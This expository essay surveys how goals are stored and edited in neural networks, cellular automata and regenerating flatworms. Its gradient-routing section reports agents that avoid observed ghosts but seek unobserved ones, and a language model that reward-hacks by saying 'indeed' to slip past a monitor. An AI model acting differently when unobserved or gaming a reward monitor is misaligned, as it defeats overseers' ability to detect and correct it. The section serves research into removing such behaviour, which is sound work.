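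There is less evidence from networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method in deep learning. In one informal test, networks learned to compute a weighted sum of two handwritten digits. Changing the sum's weights during training made the networks somewhat more modular, but the experimenter was not satisfied with the measure of modularity.

Penalising connections has produced clearer results. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, used nearly the same pattern task and kept it fixed for 25,000 generations. Some populations were selected for performance alone, and others were also selected for fewer and shorter connections. The connection penalty raised the standard modularity score from 0.18 to 0.42. With it, 56% of the networks handled the left and right sides in separate modules, and without it none did. Clune and colleagues then took networks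 that had mastered the "and" task and switched them to "or". Networks evolved with the penalty adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others. For the switch from "or" to "and", the medians were 12 and 222.5.

They also ran a version with alternating tasks and no connection cost. When the tasks alternated at the best rate, these networks became about as modular as those with a connection cost and a fixed task. Kashtan and Alon's effect therefore seems real but sensitive to experimental details.

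In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) found something similar with gradient descent. They trained networks to compute five arithmetic functions of two numbers, a and b, at once. A penalty on the size of the parameters pushed many of them to zero. In the deepest of three hidden layers, the median specialisation score rose from 0.28 without the penalty to 0.88 with a strong one. Earlier layers were still shared between tasks. The researchers could keep the parameters for one function, switch off the rest and still get mostly correct answers for that function. Without retraining, they could also connect some of the isolated parts in a new way to compute a(a + b), which the full network had already learned. Specialised parts also appeared in a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models.

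Modules do not necessarily separate goals from skills. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports that adding a connection cost to game-playing agents split their networks into one module for horizontal movement and another for vertical movement. A person could disable one direction of movement in such an agent but would have no obvious way to send it to a different target. Béna and Goodman (2021) found that building small networks from separate modules did not guarantee that each module had its own job. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that training with all the modules active produces specialists that depend on one another, while training with only a few active at a time produces modules that work individually.

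### Gradient routing

Developers can impose a particular division during training by controlling which parts of a network learn from which examples, as *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes. Training normally sends a correction, called a gradient, back through the whole network after each example. Gradient routing multiplies the correction by a mask, a set of numbers chosen for that example. A 1 lets the correction through at that point and a 0 blocks it. The mask affects only what the network learns from the example, not its output for that example.

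In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraw them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16. A separate network given only the last 16 numbers could redraw 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

They also trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed the word "California" to a single activation in thirteen of its layers. Afterwards, they could make the model write about California by adding one number to that activation. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" had become associated with it too, although the researchers had not routed them, an effect they call absorption. Their explanation is that once a region starts to learn something, it also helps with similar examples, so training does less to make the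 rest of the network learn the same thing.

Their third experiment, which involved goals directly, placed an agent on a five-by-five grid with a diamond and a ghost. Each episode ended when the agent reached either one. The researchers wanted it to seek only diamonds, but in some episodes the training program could not observe which object it had reached. The agent could detect which objects were under observation. An agent trained with ordinary penalties learned to avoid observed ghosts but go to nearby unobserved ones.

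To apply gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues gave the agent two modules and a gate that set how much each contributed to its moves. When the agent was observed reaching a diamond, the episode trained only the diamond module, and when it was observed reaching a ghost, the episode trained only the ghost module. Episodes without observation trained the whole network. After training, they turned off the ghost module, and the agent headed for diamonds whether or not they were under observation. With 5% of objects under observation, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much observation.

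The gate holds something close to an explicit goal. Its setting is easy to find, and easy to change without retraining. However, it only selects between two destinations that the agent has already learned to reach, whereas w in successor features can express any mixture of the features. Cloud and colleagues call their experimental setup simplistic and warn that in general an agent may not behave coherently after a module is removed. The method is also sensitive to the choice of examples, regions and mask values.

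Later work has tested routing on larger networks, mostly to remove knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and confined its knowledge of biology to a reserved set of parameters, which they then set to zero. The method slowed the learning of other subjects by 6%. An attacker needed seven times as much biology text to retrain the knowledge into this model as into one that had been treated with a leading method for removing knowledge after training. In separate tests on models with 8 to 64 million parameters, less of the routed knowledge leaked into the rest of the network in larger models.

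*Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports worse results. The researchers routed repeated texts to one group of neurons and all other texts to another, to separate memorised passages from general knowledge. The model was worse than an ordinary one even before they removed the memorising neurons, and removing them did further damage. They concluded that a network needs some neurons that learn from every example. This may partly explain why Shilov and colleagues got better results, since they let most of their data train the whole network.

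Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the method to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by cheating. Their reinforcement-learning experiments used language models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, and a variant that learned from recorded examples used one with 32 billion. They added two removable sets of neurons to each model. A monitor flagged only some of the cheating. Flagged attempts trained only one set, which the researchers deleted at the end.

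One small model answered simple questions and could earn extra reward by adding words such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor did not recognise "indeed", so when the researchers penalised every flagged answer, the model learned to say "indeed" all the time. Routing prevented this, although the researchers still penalised flagged answers during the part of training that ran with the set marked for deletion switched off. The 8-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic puzzles by writing code. Being flagged never lowered its reward, so it had no incentive to evade the monitor. Deleting the extra neurons almost eliminated cheating of every kind, and the model kept its improvement on the puzzles. The researchers also had to train the model on other tasks with those neurons switched off, so that it would work without them. The deletion removed a tendency they had already isolated, but it did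 not let them direct the model toward a goal of their choice.

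## Goals that exist only in the update rule

The growing NCA is a good test of the negative half of the claim, that editing a system with a diffuse goal cannot give it a new goal. The automaton builds a picture from a single cell and repairs it after damage, but its designers gave it no input, register or gate to specify the picture. Since 2021, several teams have tried to make trained automata grow something else.

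### How the growing NCA works

Each cell in the standard design has 16 numbers. Three give its red, green and blue, and a fourth, called alpha, gives its opacity and shows whether the cell is alive. The other twelve, called hidden channels, have no assigned meaning, and the network can use them to store information and pass it on.

Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026), in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, describe how a cell updates its state in a single step. For each of the 16 channels, the cell takes its own value and two estimates of how steeply that value changes around it, horizontally and vertically. The shared network turns these 48 numbers into 128 intermediate results and then into 16 changes, one per channel, which the cell adds to its state.

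In the original design, each cell has a 50% chance of skipping its update at each step, so the automaton has to work without its cells updating in sync. A cell counts as dead if no cell in the three-by-three neighbourhood centred on it has an alpha above 0.1, and the program resets a dead cell's values to zero.

A training run starts from one living cell, called the seed, and lasts between 64 and 96 steps. The training program then compares the visible channels with the target picture, Y:

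loss = average over the grid of (visible numbers − Y)²

It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. Y appears in the loss but not in the update rule, so the trained automaton runs without Y.

Mordvintsev and colleagues found that an automaton trained only to grow a picture often failed to keep it. Some patterns exploded after reaching the target and others decayed. To make the picture last, they started new runs from a pool of grids saved from earlier runs, so the training also covered what happens after the picture is finished. To strengthen repair, they damaged some of these grids first. *Transient State Reorganization and Cell Differentiation* (Sato, Masumori and Ikegami, 2026) followed this method, drawing eight grids at a time from a pool of 1,024 and blanking out a circular patch in three of them. Some ability to repair damage appears even without this step. According to Quanta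 Magazine, Mordvintsev's virtual butterflies first regrew lost parts spontaneously.

A goal is an outcome that a system returns to after a disturbance. By this definition, the automata trained with damage clearly have a goal, while those trained only to reach a picture barely do.

### Where the picture is

Even when the lizard is finished, the state of the grid is only the automaton's progress so far, like the running estimate in the program that computes √2. The state doesn't hold the goal, since the lizard grows back if someone erases part of it.

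A simpler argument is that different automata can grow different pictures from the same seed. Sato and colleagues trained 48 automata to grow three emoji: a lizard, a smiling face and a spider's web. Each automaton started with the seed's alpha and hidden channels set to 1 and every other number in the grid set to 0. Since the starting grid was the same for all three pictures, the difference must lie in the parameters.

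The lizard's tail can't be located in the parameters either, because every cell uses the same network and no parameter belongs to one part of the body. The hidden channels offer no obvious place to look. As an automaton grows, its channels form groups with similar spatial patterns, but Sato and colleagues found that the number of groups and the channels in each varied even between automata trained on the same picture. A channel in a particular automaton could still have a special role, but a researcher who found one would have to start the search again in the next automaton.

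Repair also depends on the cells acting collectively. When Masumori and colleagues blocked small changes in cells beyond a set radius but allowed larger ones, recovery from damage was significantly worse, even though most of the cells lay inside the radius.

In this design, each new picture requires a new set of parameters. *Neural Cellular Automata Manifold* (Hernandez, Vilalta and Moreno-Noguer, 2021) adds a second network that produces these sets. This network can represent up to 50,000 automata, each with a list of 512 numbers. It plays the same role as the program that rewrites the walker's table. The two networks together have an explicit goal, the list of 512 numbers, but each automaton they produce has a diffuse one.

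### Adding foreign cells

Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata*, tried two ways of redirecting an automaton that grew a green lizard. Neither changed the automaton's parameters. In the first, they planted foreign cells among the original ones. The foreign cells had the same kind of network but different parameters, trained to turn the whole body into a tailless lizard or a red one. A foreign cell could influence an original cell only through its own state, which neighbouring cells take as input.

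For the tailless lizard, each body cell outside the tail had a 10% chance of being foreign, and the tail had no foreign cells. The results depended on where the foreign cells fell. Sometimes the tail disappeared, sometimes it only shrank, and sometimes the whole pattern became unstable.

The attempt to make a red lizard with 10% foreign cells failed completely. The original target had no red areas, so the original network might have been unable to produce the colour. The researchers raised the proportion of foreign cells until the attempt worked, at 60%. When they hid the foreign cells at step 500, they saw that a handful of the original cells had turned red, so the original network could produce the colour. But the pattern became very unstable when it ran for longer than it had in training, and it was also unstable with 20 to 30% foreign cells.

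This is poor retargeting. When 60% of the cells follow a rule trained to produce a red lizard, most of the lizard is a new system, and that system recoloured only a few of the old cells.

The same method worked far better on another automaton. In *Self-classifying MNIST Digits* (2020), the cells form a handwritten digit and have to agree on which digit it is, although each cell communicates only with its neighbours. Randazzo and colleagues trained foreign cells to get every digit classified as an eight. This took as few as 2,000 training steps, about a hundredth of the number needed for the original automaton. They trained with 10% foreign cells, but far fewer were often enough, and they demonstrated the attack with 1%. When they removed the foreign cells, most digits returned to the correct classification.

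Randazzo and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what each automaton had to do in training. If someone turns a 1 into a 7 by adding a stroke at the top while the digit automaton is running, the cells at the bottom still have the same neighbours, so they can switch to the new answer only in response to signals from far away. The lizard's cells never had to become part of anything else. The researchers therefore describe the digit cells as more "trusting" of long-distance signals, and they suspect that a growing automaton trained on many pictures would also be easier to hijack.

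The explanation is plausible, but this comparison can't confirm it, because the tasks also differ in whether the automaton had been trained to produce the target output. Eight was already one of the digit automaton's ten possible answers, so the foreign cells only had to trigger it in the wrong circumstances. The lizard automaton had never been trained to produce anything red or tailless.

Foreign cells are much more effective if they can spread. In *Adversarial Takeover of Neural Cellular Automata*, Cavuoti, Sacco and colleagues (2022) gave each kind of cell its own alpha channel. New cells could grow only beside mature cells of their own kind, and neither kind could directly change the other's alpha. To take over, the foreign cells had to change their own states in ways that killed neighbouring original cells. At first they never did this, so the researchers added a penalty to the loss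 for original cells that survived. After that, a two-by-two square of foreign cells at a random place in the body was enough to turn the green lizard red, remove its tail, or turn a bug into a butterfly.

The butterfly is the most dramatic change of target in any of these experiments, but the original rule was not retargeted. The foreign cells spread and replaced the original ones throughout the body, so the procedure amounts to training a new automaton and substituting it for the old one.

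Some takeovers needed many more cells. Cavuoti and colleagues also tried to take over automata that formed their picture and then lost it, by introducing foreign cells at step 60 that would preserve the picture. A three-by-three square of foreign cells was enough for a lizard that started to decay at about step 200. For a butterfly that vanished at about step 120, 3% of the cells had to be foreign, and for a firework that exploded at about step 140, around half did.

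A further experiment penalised the foreign cells for having parameters unlike the original ones. Training still produced cells that could turn the lizard red, although the parameters had to change more when there were fewer foreign cells at the start. So a new outcome does not necessarily require a very different rule.

### Multiplying every cell's state

In their second method, Randazzo and colleagues kept all the original cells and altered their states. At every step, they multiplied the 16 numbers in each living cell by the same 16-by-16 matrix, which replaced each number with a weighted sum of all 16. The matrix was symmetric (the entry in row i, column j equals the entry in row j, column i), so only 136 of its 256 entries could be chosen freely, compared with about 8,000 parameters in the network.

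Repeatedly multiplying a channel by a number below 1 can reliably switch it off, because the value shrinks toward zero. Adding a fixed amount to each channel would have been a simpler edit, but it can't reliably switch a channel off because an amount added at every step usually drives the value toward infinity.

The researchers started from the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and trained its entries much as they would train an automaton, with an altered lizard as the target. The six targets included red, blue, tailless and headless lizards and lizards with missing legs. This worked much better than planting foreign cells. The matrices could produce the altered lizard from a seed and convert a fully grown lizard.

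Removing the head was the least successful edit. The lizard also lost other details, such as the white colouring on its back. Randazzo and colleagues suggest that a single structure in the cells' states contributes to both the head and the white markings, and that an edit as simple as one matrix had to suppress both. No part of the automaton's design ties the head to the markings, so this side effect would have been hard to predict.

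A trained matrix also works as a crude dial. If A is the matrix that removes the tail and I is the identity matrix, the researchers can apply a fraction k of the change with

A(k) = kA + (1 − k)I

Suppose A multiplies some combination of channels by 0.9 at each step. With k = ½ the factor is 0.95, with k = 0 it is 1, and with k = −1 it is 1.1, which strengthens what A was trained to weaken. As k went from 1 to 0, the tail became more complete. Negative values gave the lizard a longer tail than the original, although nobody had trained the matrix to do that. At more negative values, the lizard became unstable and eventually grew without limit. Randazzo and colleagues compare this to cancer and think that the matrix disrupted the processes that keep growth in check.

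They also combined matrices trained for different purposes. If B is the matrix that removes the legs, the combination is

k₁A + k₂B + (1 − k₁ − k₂)I

In theory, this should work well if A and B stretch and shrink the same combinations of channels, but separately trained matrices generally don't. Still, the tailless and legless matrices together produced almost the desired lizard, even at full strength, but it drifted vertically across the grid. Many other combinations also worked, and they were generally more stable when the fractions added up to no more than 1.

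When the researchers stopped applying the matrix, the tail grew back, and the other alterations also reverted. While the matrix is being applied, it changes the rule as much as the state, because every step consists of the old update and a multiplication by the matrix. This is like tilting the bowl, which moves the ball only while someone holds the bowl at that angle.

A brief push can have a lasting effect if training has created a second attractor. In *Visualising the Attractor Landscape of Neural Cellular Automata*, Stovold, Kvalsund and colleagues (2026) studied an automaton that grows a green gecko, turns it blue in response to a signal, and turns it green again at the next signal. They treated the whole grid of 60 by 60 cells, with 17 numbers in each, as a single point, compressed it to two dimensions, and found a simple loop between a green attractor and a blue one. When they plotted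 individual cells instead, they saw many clusters, and which one a cell settled in depended on its neighbours.

They then erased the middle of a blue gecko. The gecko healed but came back green. The map of the two attractors suggests that the damage pushed the state into the green attractor's basin rather than rewriting a target.

### Small changes to the parameters

Hartl and colleagues edited the parameters themselves. Their automata are somewhat larger than the standard ones, with 32 numbers in each cell and 12,416 parameters in total. Nearly all of these are in two weight matrices, 96 by 96 and 96 by 32.

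They used low-rank adapters, a method that engineers often use to adjust language models. A rank-one adapter for a grid of multipliers W consists of a column of numbers a and a row of numbers b. Multiplying each entry of a by each entry of b gives a grid of the same size as W, which the editor scales and adds:

new W = W + β × a × b

The adapter for the first grid contains 96 + 96 numbers and the adapter for the second contains 96 + 32, for a total of 320. That is only 2.6% of the 12,288 multipliers in the two grids, but once multiplied out, the adapters can change all of those multipliers at once.

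Hartl and colleagues trained one such adapter to change the width of a blue fish and another to change its height. The original fish was 37 pixels wide and 37 high, and the training covered the 25 combinations of widths and heights of 25, 31, 37, 43 and 49 pixels. They made β proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the new size to the original, so doubling the width and halving it are equal and opposite edits. The adapters worked for all 25 combinations and generalised well to sizes outside the training set, in tests that ranged from 15 to 57 pixels.

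With no further training, the adapters also resized pictures of a different fish, a green lizard and a red fire extinguisher, and largely preserved each picture's internal features. This is good evidence that the adapters control size in general and don't just encode 25 versions of one fish.

The size adapters work across pictures because all the automata are variations on one base network. Hartl and colleagues first trained this base on 120 emoji at once, giving each emoji its own rank-16 adapter of 5,120 numbers. The base has no target picture of its own, and adding an emoji's adapter makes it grow that emoji. The researchers don't expect the size adapters to work on automata trained separately, since two networks can do exactly the same thing with their channels in a different order.

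The researchers then froze the base and trained about 25,000 more rank-16 adapters, each for one emoji in one company's style. They looked for the directions in which the adapters' parameter changes varied most. The first corresponded mainly to width and the second to height, with correlations of about 0.7 in magnitude. Adding or subtracting these directions stretched or compressed a cowboy hat that the automaton was growing.

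They found other directions by subtracting one average adapter from another. Emoji in the OpenMoji collection have thick black outlines. Subtracting the average adapter for all other emoji from the OpenMoji average gave a direction that added black outlines to other pictures. The same calculation with emoji made of two similar halves, such as twins, gave a direction that split a picture into two copies. Applied strongly enough, this direction made the automaton reliably grow and maintain both copies. The reverse direction fused pairs, sometimes with a loss of detail.

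The directions for width and height also changed the brightness, and the one for black outlines also shrank the picture. Very different directions could produce the same effects. The width and height directions that emerged from the 25,000 adapters had almost nothing in common with the ones the researchers had trained on the blue fish, although both sets changed the size. A few directions together captured only coarse features, and reproducing an emoji in fine detail required combining thousands.

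Hartl and colleagues failed to find a direction that would improve repair. Their automata had learned to grow and maintain their shapes, but had been trained without damage. They first added an adapter to a finished automaton and trained it with damage, but the automaton's repair did not improve much. They then trained a fresh adapter for one emoji on the shared base, with damage from the start, and that automaton did repair itself better. They subtracted the ordinary adapter for the same emoji from this one and added the difference to the automaton for another emoji, which left it largely dysfunctional. The two adapters for the first emoji were almost completely unrelated, even though they grew the same picture, which suggests that repair relied on a different way of building it.

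### What remains of "cannot"

Randazzo and colleagues made an automaton grow a tailless lizard without changing any of the automaton's parameters. The claim that nobody can redirect a diffuse goal without retraining the system is therefore false if taken literally.

A defender of the claim could call the matrix an added dial, as with the tilted bowl. But if every successful edit proves that the goal was explicit, no experiment can count against the claim. It is fairer to judge the system as training left it. The original lizard automaton had no known number that someone could replace to remove the tail. The researchers had to create a control by optimisation, using a picture of the result they wanted.

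The matrices save less work than their small size suggests, because finding one takes a training run with a target picture, just as retraining the automaton would. The size adapters save more. After one training run, an editor can set any width and height within a wide range, for many different pictures, by changing two numbers. For changes of size, this is close to editing the walker's register.

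No comparable control exists for the whole picture. Tails, colours, outlines and sizes are features of something the automaton could already grow. To get an entirely different picture, Cavuoti and colleagues had to replace the cells, and Hartl and colleagues had to train a new adapter with 5,120 numbers for 10,000 updates. The shared base makes this easier than starting from nothing because it already contains what the automata have in common. Training on 120 pictures had partly separated the ability to grow a picture from the choice of which picture to grow, but changing that choice still required changing the parameters.

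How long each edit lasted also fits the view that the goal is in the parameters. An adapter changes the parameters, so the automaton grows and maintains the new size by itself. The matrix changes only the cells' states, and the old lizard returns when the multiplication stops. But Randazzo and colleagues trained the matrices only for their effect while being applied, so a different edit to the state might still produce a lasting change. They attribute the lizard's recovery partly to its strong ability to repair itself, and think automata that are worse at this might not recover.

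## Goals held as a code in growing tissue

An automaton trained to grow one picture has no number that someone could change to make it grow a different one. In several later designs, a single set of parameters can grow many pictures, and a short code determines which one. If the positive half of the claim is right, changing the code should make the same tissue grow something else without further training.

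### A code added to every cell

Sudhakaran, Najarro and Risi (2022), in *Goal-Guided Neural Cellular Automata*, added a second small network, the goal encoder, to the standard growing automaton. Its input, g, is a list of ten numbers that stands for one of ten emoji, with a 1 in the chosen emoji's place and zeros elsewhere. The encoder turns g into another list, e(g), with one number for each hidden channel. At every step, the program adds e(g) to the hidden channels of every living cell, and the shared network then computes the update:

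x(t+1) = f(x(t) + e(g); θ)

The matrices that removed the lizard's tail also altered every living cell at every step, but researchers trained those matrices after the automaton was finished. Here they trained the encoder and the automaton together, so f learned to respond to the code.

Training also covered changes of goal. Each run paired a randomly chosen emoji with a grid from a pool of earlier results, so the automaton often had to turn one finished emoji into another. After training, a person could change a grown emoji into any of the other nine by moving the 1 in the list. The automaton has 10,167 parameters and the encoder has 1,888, together about one and a half times as many as the original automaton needs for a single emoji.

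There is little evidence on how the system responds to codes it wasn't trained on. Sudhakaran and colleagues report that it can interpolate between emoji, showing a mixture of features from both, but this doesn't show that it can produce a new picture of someone's choosing. They also tried an encoder that takes the emoji itself as input, which produced sharper results but added more than 100,000 parameters. In principle, a person could give this encoder an eleventh picture, but they don't report trying this.

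A second experiment went further beyond the training. The picture was always a salamander, and the code stood for one of five movements: up, down, left, right or staying in place. The researchers trained the automaton to move the salamander one pixel every eight steps on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. They then steered the salamander by hand around a grid of 192 by 192 cells, changing direction erratically for thousands of steps, and it kept its shape. The routes were new, although the salamander was always following one of the five trained codes. Because the code can change at any time, a few trained goals can produce many new outcomes.

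In *Conditional Morphogenesis*, Sakour (2025) grew the ten handwritten digits in a similar way, giving every cell a code as an extra input at every step. A separate digit-reading network correctly identified 96.3% of 1,000 grown digits. Its main error was reading about 30% of the 1s as 8s. When Sakour blanked half the active pixels of finished digits, they recovered almost perfectly within 48 steps, although the training had included no damage. The digits therefore qualify as goals. But every training run began from a single-pixel seed, so it's unclear whether a grown 3 would turn into a 7 if someone changed the code.

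### A code in the seed

In both of these designs, the program supplies the code to every cell at every step from outside the tissue. *EngramNCA* (Guichard, Reimers and colleagues, 2025) puts the code in the tissue itself. Each cell has 16 channels, eight of which are private. A cell's neighbours can't read its private channels, and the growth rule can't change them. At the start, the seed cell's private channels contain a code, and every other cell's contain zeros. The seed can influence the rest of the tissue only through its public channels.

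One trained automaton grows a blue square, a green circle or a red triangle, depending on which code a person writes into the seed before growth begins. Several seeds with different codes can grow on the same grid. Their shapes stay largely distinct when the seeds are close together, even though the training included no such crowding.

Guichard and colleagues also tried codes that combined two of the trained ones. The automaton grew a stable, distorted overlap of the two shapes, in one or both of their colours. The walker whose rule works only for square 3 could not do as much. Still, the untrained codes produced only blends, and nothing suggests that any code would produce a star.

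To grow more complicated bodies, the researchers first taught the growth rule to make the separate parts of a lizard. They then fixed its parameters and trained a second network that changes only the private channels. Starting from a seed with the code for the torso, the second network changed the codes of other cells so that the legs, tail and head grew in the right places. The finished lizard kept its shape when the researchers switched the second network off.

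This method also built a rougher lizard out of squares, circles and triangles. The second network could therefore use the first network's skills for a target they weren't meant for, but this took new training, and the lizard grew only from the exact seed code used in that training. To get both a lizard and a butterfly from the same two networks, the researchers added another private channel to select the animal and trained the second network on both, but the quality of the lizard fell.

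In preliminary tests, as the researchers made more of the hidden channels private, automata reproduced a lizard less accurately and regrew it less well after damage. Cells cannot communicate through a channel reserved for a protected code.

### A code in the starting pattern

Montero, Najarro and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Developmental Scaffoldings to Guide Self-Organisation*, took the goal out of the update rule altogether and put it in the conditions at the start. Their inspiration was the animal egg, in which the mother lays down uneven concentrations of certain molecules before development begins. In their model, a generator network takes the coordinates of a cell, passes them through a series of sine functions and produces the cell's starting colour and opacity. A code for each target sets the strength of the waves. The automaton then runs from this starting pattern by itself:

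x(0) = p(g)
x(t+1) = f(x(t); θ)

Here p is the generator and g is the code. The second line is the equation for a diffuse goal, because f never receives g. The code only sets the automaton's starting pattern, much as overwriting the running estimate with a negative number sends the square-root program to −√2. Once growth has begun, only the developing picture holds the choice, so getting a different picture means starting again with a different pattern.

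The researchers trained the generator and the automaton together on 20 emoji, including several flowers and butterflies. The cells could not sense direction, so from a symmetrical start they could not have told left from right. The starting pattern supplied the missing information about position.

They also expected it to be easier for the automaton to produce new pictures similar to the trained ones, but the results of that test were "underwhelming". They blame the training method, which usually needs a lot of data before a network generalises. They did not use a pool of earlier results to make the finished pictures last, so it's uncertain whether all the pictures are goals the automaton would return to.

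The starting patterns only loosely resemble their targets. Montero and colleagues tried to predict each target's pixels from the corresponding pixels of the starting pattern and did worse than chance, although a measure of the information shared between the two was above zero. A more powerful generator could have drawn more of the target itself, but its patterns did not contain substantially more information about the target and scored lower on a measure of structural similarity to it. An observer can see some of the target's features in the starting patterns, such as the matching halves of a butterfly, but most of the detail is missing. Montero and colleagues conclude that a good starting pattern is one from which the automaton can easily reach the target, even if the pattern itself is quite different.

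In another version, the pattern covered only a small, egg-like ellipse from which the tissue had to grow. The patterns then formed waves or stripes, although none of the targets was striped. They resembled the bands of gene activity in an early fruit fly embryo.

So a swappable code may be hard to read. Anyone who has the pattern for a butterfly can copy it onto a blank grid and get a butterfly, just as an engineer can copy the walker's register without knowing that 71 stands for square 3. But the easiest way to learn an unfamiliar pattern's target would be to run the automaton.

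The researchers compared their model, an automaton with starting patterns, with a goal-guided automaton. They first trained both with each cell having a 75% chance of updating at every step, then lowered the chance to as little as 25%. The automaton with starting patterns got only slightly worse, while the goal-guided one quickly broke down, even though it had more steps in which to finish. When they instead trained both with every cell updating at every step, both did badly under noise, with no significant difference between them.

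The result is better evidence about how cells get information about their position than about where to keep a goal. The goal-guided automaton had to work out each cell's position from signals travelling inward from the edges of the grid, and unreliable cells disrupted those signals. The other automaton had position information in every cell from the start. Sudhakaran and colleagues' salamander, trained with every cell updating, still moved and roughly kept its shape when only 75% of the cells updated at each step. With 25 to 50%, it lost its shape but still moved slightly in the right direction.

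The second test measured how well each model could store multiple pictures. The researchers shrank both models until performance suffered, to about 1,400 parameters for the one with starting patterns and 1,500 for the goal-guided one, and trained them on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 pictures. Errors rose with the number of pictures in both models, but much less in the one with starting patterns. Some of that model's parameters hold what is particular to each picture, so its update rule has less to store.

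| Design | What a person swaps | When | Trained targets | Results of untrained codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-guided automaton | Numbers added to every living cell | At any step | 10 emoji, or 5 movements of one emoji | Mixtures of trained emoji |
| EngramNCA | Private channels of the seed | Before growth | 3 simple shapes | Stable, distorted overlaps |
| Starting patterns | Initial colours of the grid | Before growth | 20 emoji | Little success with similar pictures |

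The positive half of the claim therefore holds in these systems for targets used in training. A person can select any of them by changing a few numbers, and the tissue then grows it about as well as it grows the others. An explicit code does not by itself enable the tissue to grow new targets.

### Flatworms that regrow two heads

Planarians are small flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a piece. If someone cuts off a worm's head and tail, the trunk grows a new head at the front wound and a new tail at the back, and growth stops when the body is complete. No designer gave the worm a code, so biologists have to disturb the animal to find out whether it has one.

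The most striking disturbances are electrical. Every cell maintains a voltage across its outer membrane, with the inside usually negative. Charged particles also flow between neighbouring cells through channels called gap junctions. In *Dugesia japonica*, cells in the head are depolarised (less negative inside) compared with those in the tail.

In 2010 Oviedo and colleagues blocked the gap junctions in pieces of these worms with octanol, an alcohol. Some pieces grew a head at both ends, including every piece taken from just in front of the tail. Silencing three genes for gap-junction proteins had the same effect, which suggests that the blocked junctions were responsible, rather than some other effect of the octanol. When the researchers later cut the two-headed worms in plain water, the worms regrew two heads.

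Durant, Morokuma and colleagues repeated the treatment on trunk pieces and also followed the worms that seemed unaffected (*Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, 2017). Within half an hour of cutting, they put the pieces in spring water with 127 micromolar octanol. They replaced the solution daily for three days, then moved the worms to plain water and examined them on day 21. Of nearly 600 pieces, 25% had grown two heads, 72% looked normal, and about 3% had irregular bodies without eyes.

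The researchers then cut both heads off 100 of the two-headed worms in plain water, and all 100 regrew two heads. Octanol leaves the tissues within a day, but the worms kept regrowing two heads through further rounds of cutting over several months, until they were too small to cut. Two-headed worms that reproduced by splitting in two also produced two-headed worms. In the terms used for automata, the worms pursue the new outcome competently and return to it after severe damage.

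A second head does not always leave such a lasting change. *Spontaneous ectopic head formation enables reversal of the body axis polarity* describes a microscopic flatworm that sometimes spontaneously grows a second head. Cutting up double-headed worms showed that the double head was not heritable.

### The hidden change

Biologists would normally assume that the treatment had failed in the 72% that looked normal. Durant and colleagues cut 155 of these worms in plain water, and 23% grew two heads. Untreated pieces of the same size never did so in their experiments. The worms that still looked normal produced about the same mixture when cut again. If three quarters stay one-headed in each round, the one-headed share of a treated group falls to about 56% after the second round and 42% after the third.

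When the researchers cut 439 normal-looking worms and treated them with octanol again, 24.5% grew two heads, about the same proportion as in plain water. Two pieces cut from the same fragment could also develop differently, so chance seems to determine the outcome separately in each piece.

When the researchers compared the altered worms with untreated ones, a voltage-sensitive dye showed an extra depolarised region near the altered worms' tails, similar to the one in the head. The tails contained no hidden head tissue. A gene that marks the developing head and another that marks the tail had normal activity, and dividing stem cells were in their usual places.

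The dye images show only the outermost layers of cells, to a depth of about 50 micrometres. The comparison concentrated on worms that later grew two heads, so it doesn't establish whether the images could have been used to predict which worms given the same treatment would do so.

The reversal is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the voltage to produce it. The drug SCH-28080 blocks an ion pump and makes the insides of planarian cells more negative. When the researchers cut 102 two-headed worms and treated them with the drug, 34% grew back with one head, while all 102 control worms remained two-headed. The restored worms stayed one-headed through at least four more rounds of cutting. In normal-looking altered worms, the drug reduced the rate of two-headed regrowth to 1%.

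The important result is that the worms continued to grow only one head in later rounds, without any more of the drug. It's not surprising that the drug suppressed a second head while it was present, because it can also produce headless worms, according to the review *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration*.

### A stored target or a switch

Levin, whose laboratory carried out the 2017 experiments, interprets the pattern of voltages as a memory of the body that the worm should build. On this view, the pattern works like a thermostat's setting, and after the experimenters changed it, the same cells with the same genes built and defended a different body. A worm's present anatomy doesn't reveal the setting, just as a room's temperature doesn't reveal that someone has just turned the dial. The Scientist's *Flatworms synapses steer body shape* quotes Levin's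 statement that the target form "can be edited to diverge from the current anatomy".

Regeneration also gives a reason to look for some kind of memory in the body. Bessonov, Levin and colleagues (2015), in *On a Model of Pattern Regeneration Based on Cell Memory*, point out that a two-headed worm with both heads cut off and a normal worm with its head cut off can be trimmed to the same arrangement of cells, yet the first regrows two heads and the second regrows one. Their genes are also the same, so some other part of their state must differ.

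But the normal-looking altered worms do not fit the comparison with a thermostat very well. If octanol had written "two heads" into their memory, nearly all of them should grow two heads at the next cut, but only about a quarter do. Durant and colleagues model this as a breakdown of memory. They propose that in a normal worm, a signal travels from front to back and ensures that the rear wound grows a tail. Octanol interrupts the signal, and heads and tails then compete at random. The regrown tail is depolarised, which blocks the signal from then on, so the competition resumes at each later cut. In this model, octanol disables a mechanism that reliably selected the old target, rather than writing a new one.

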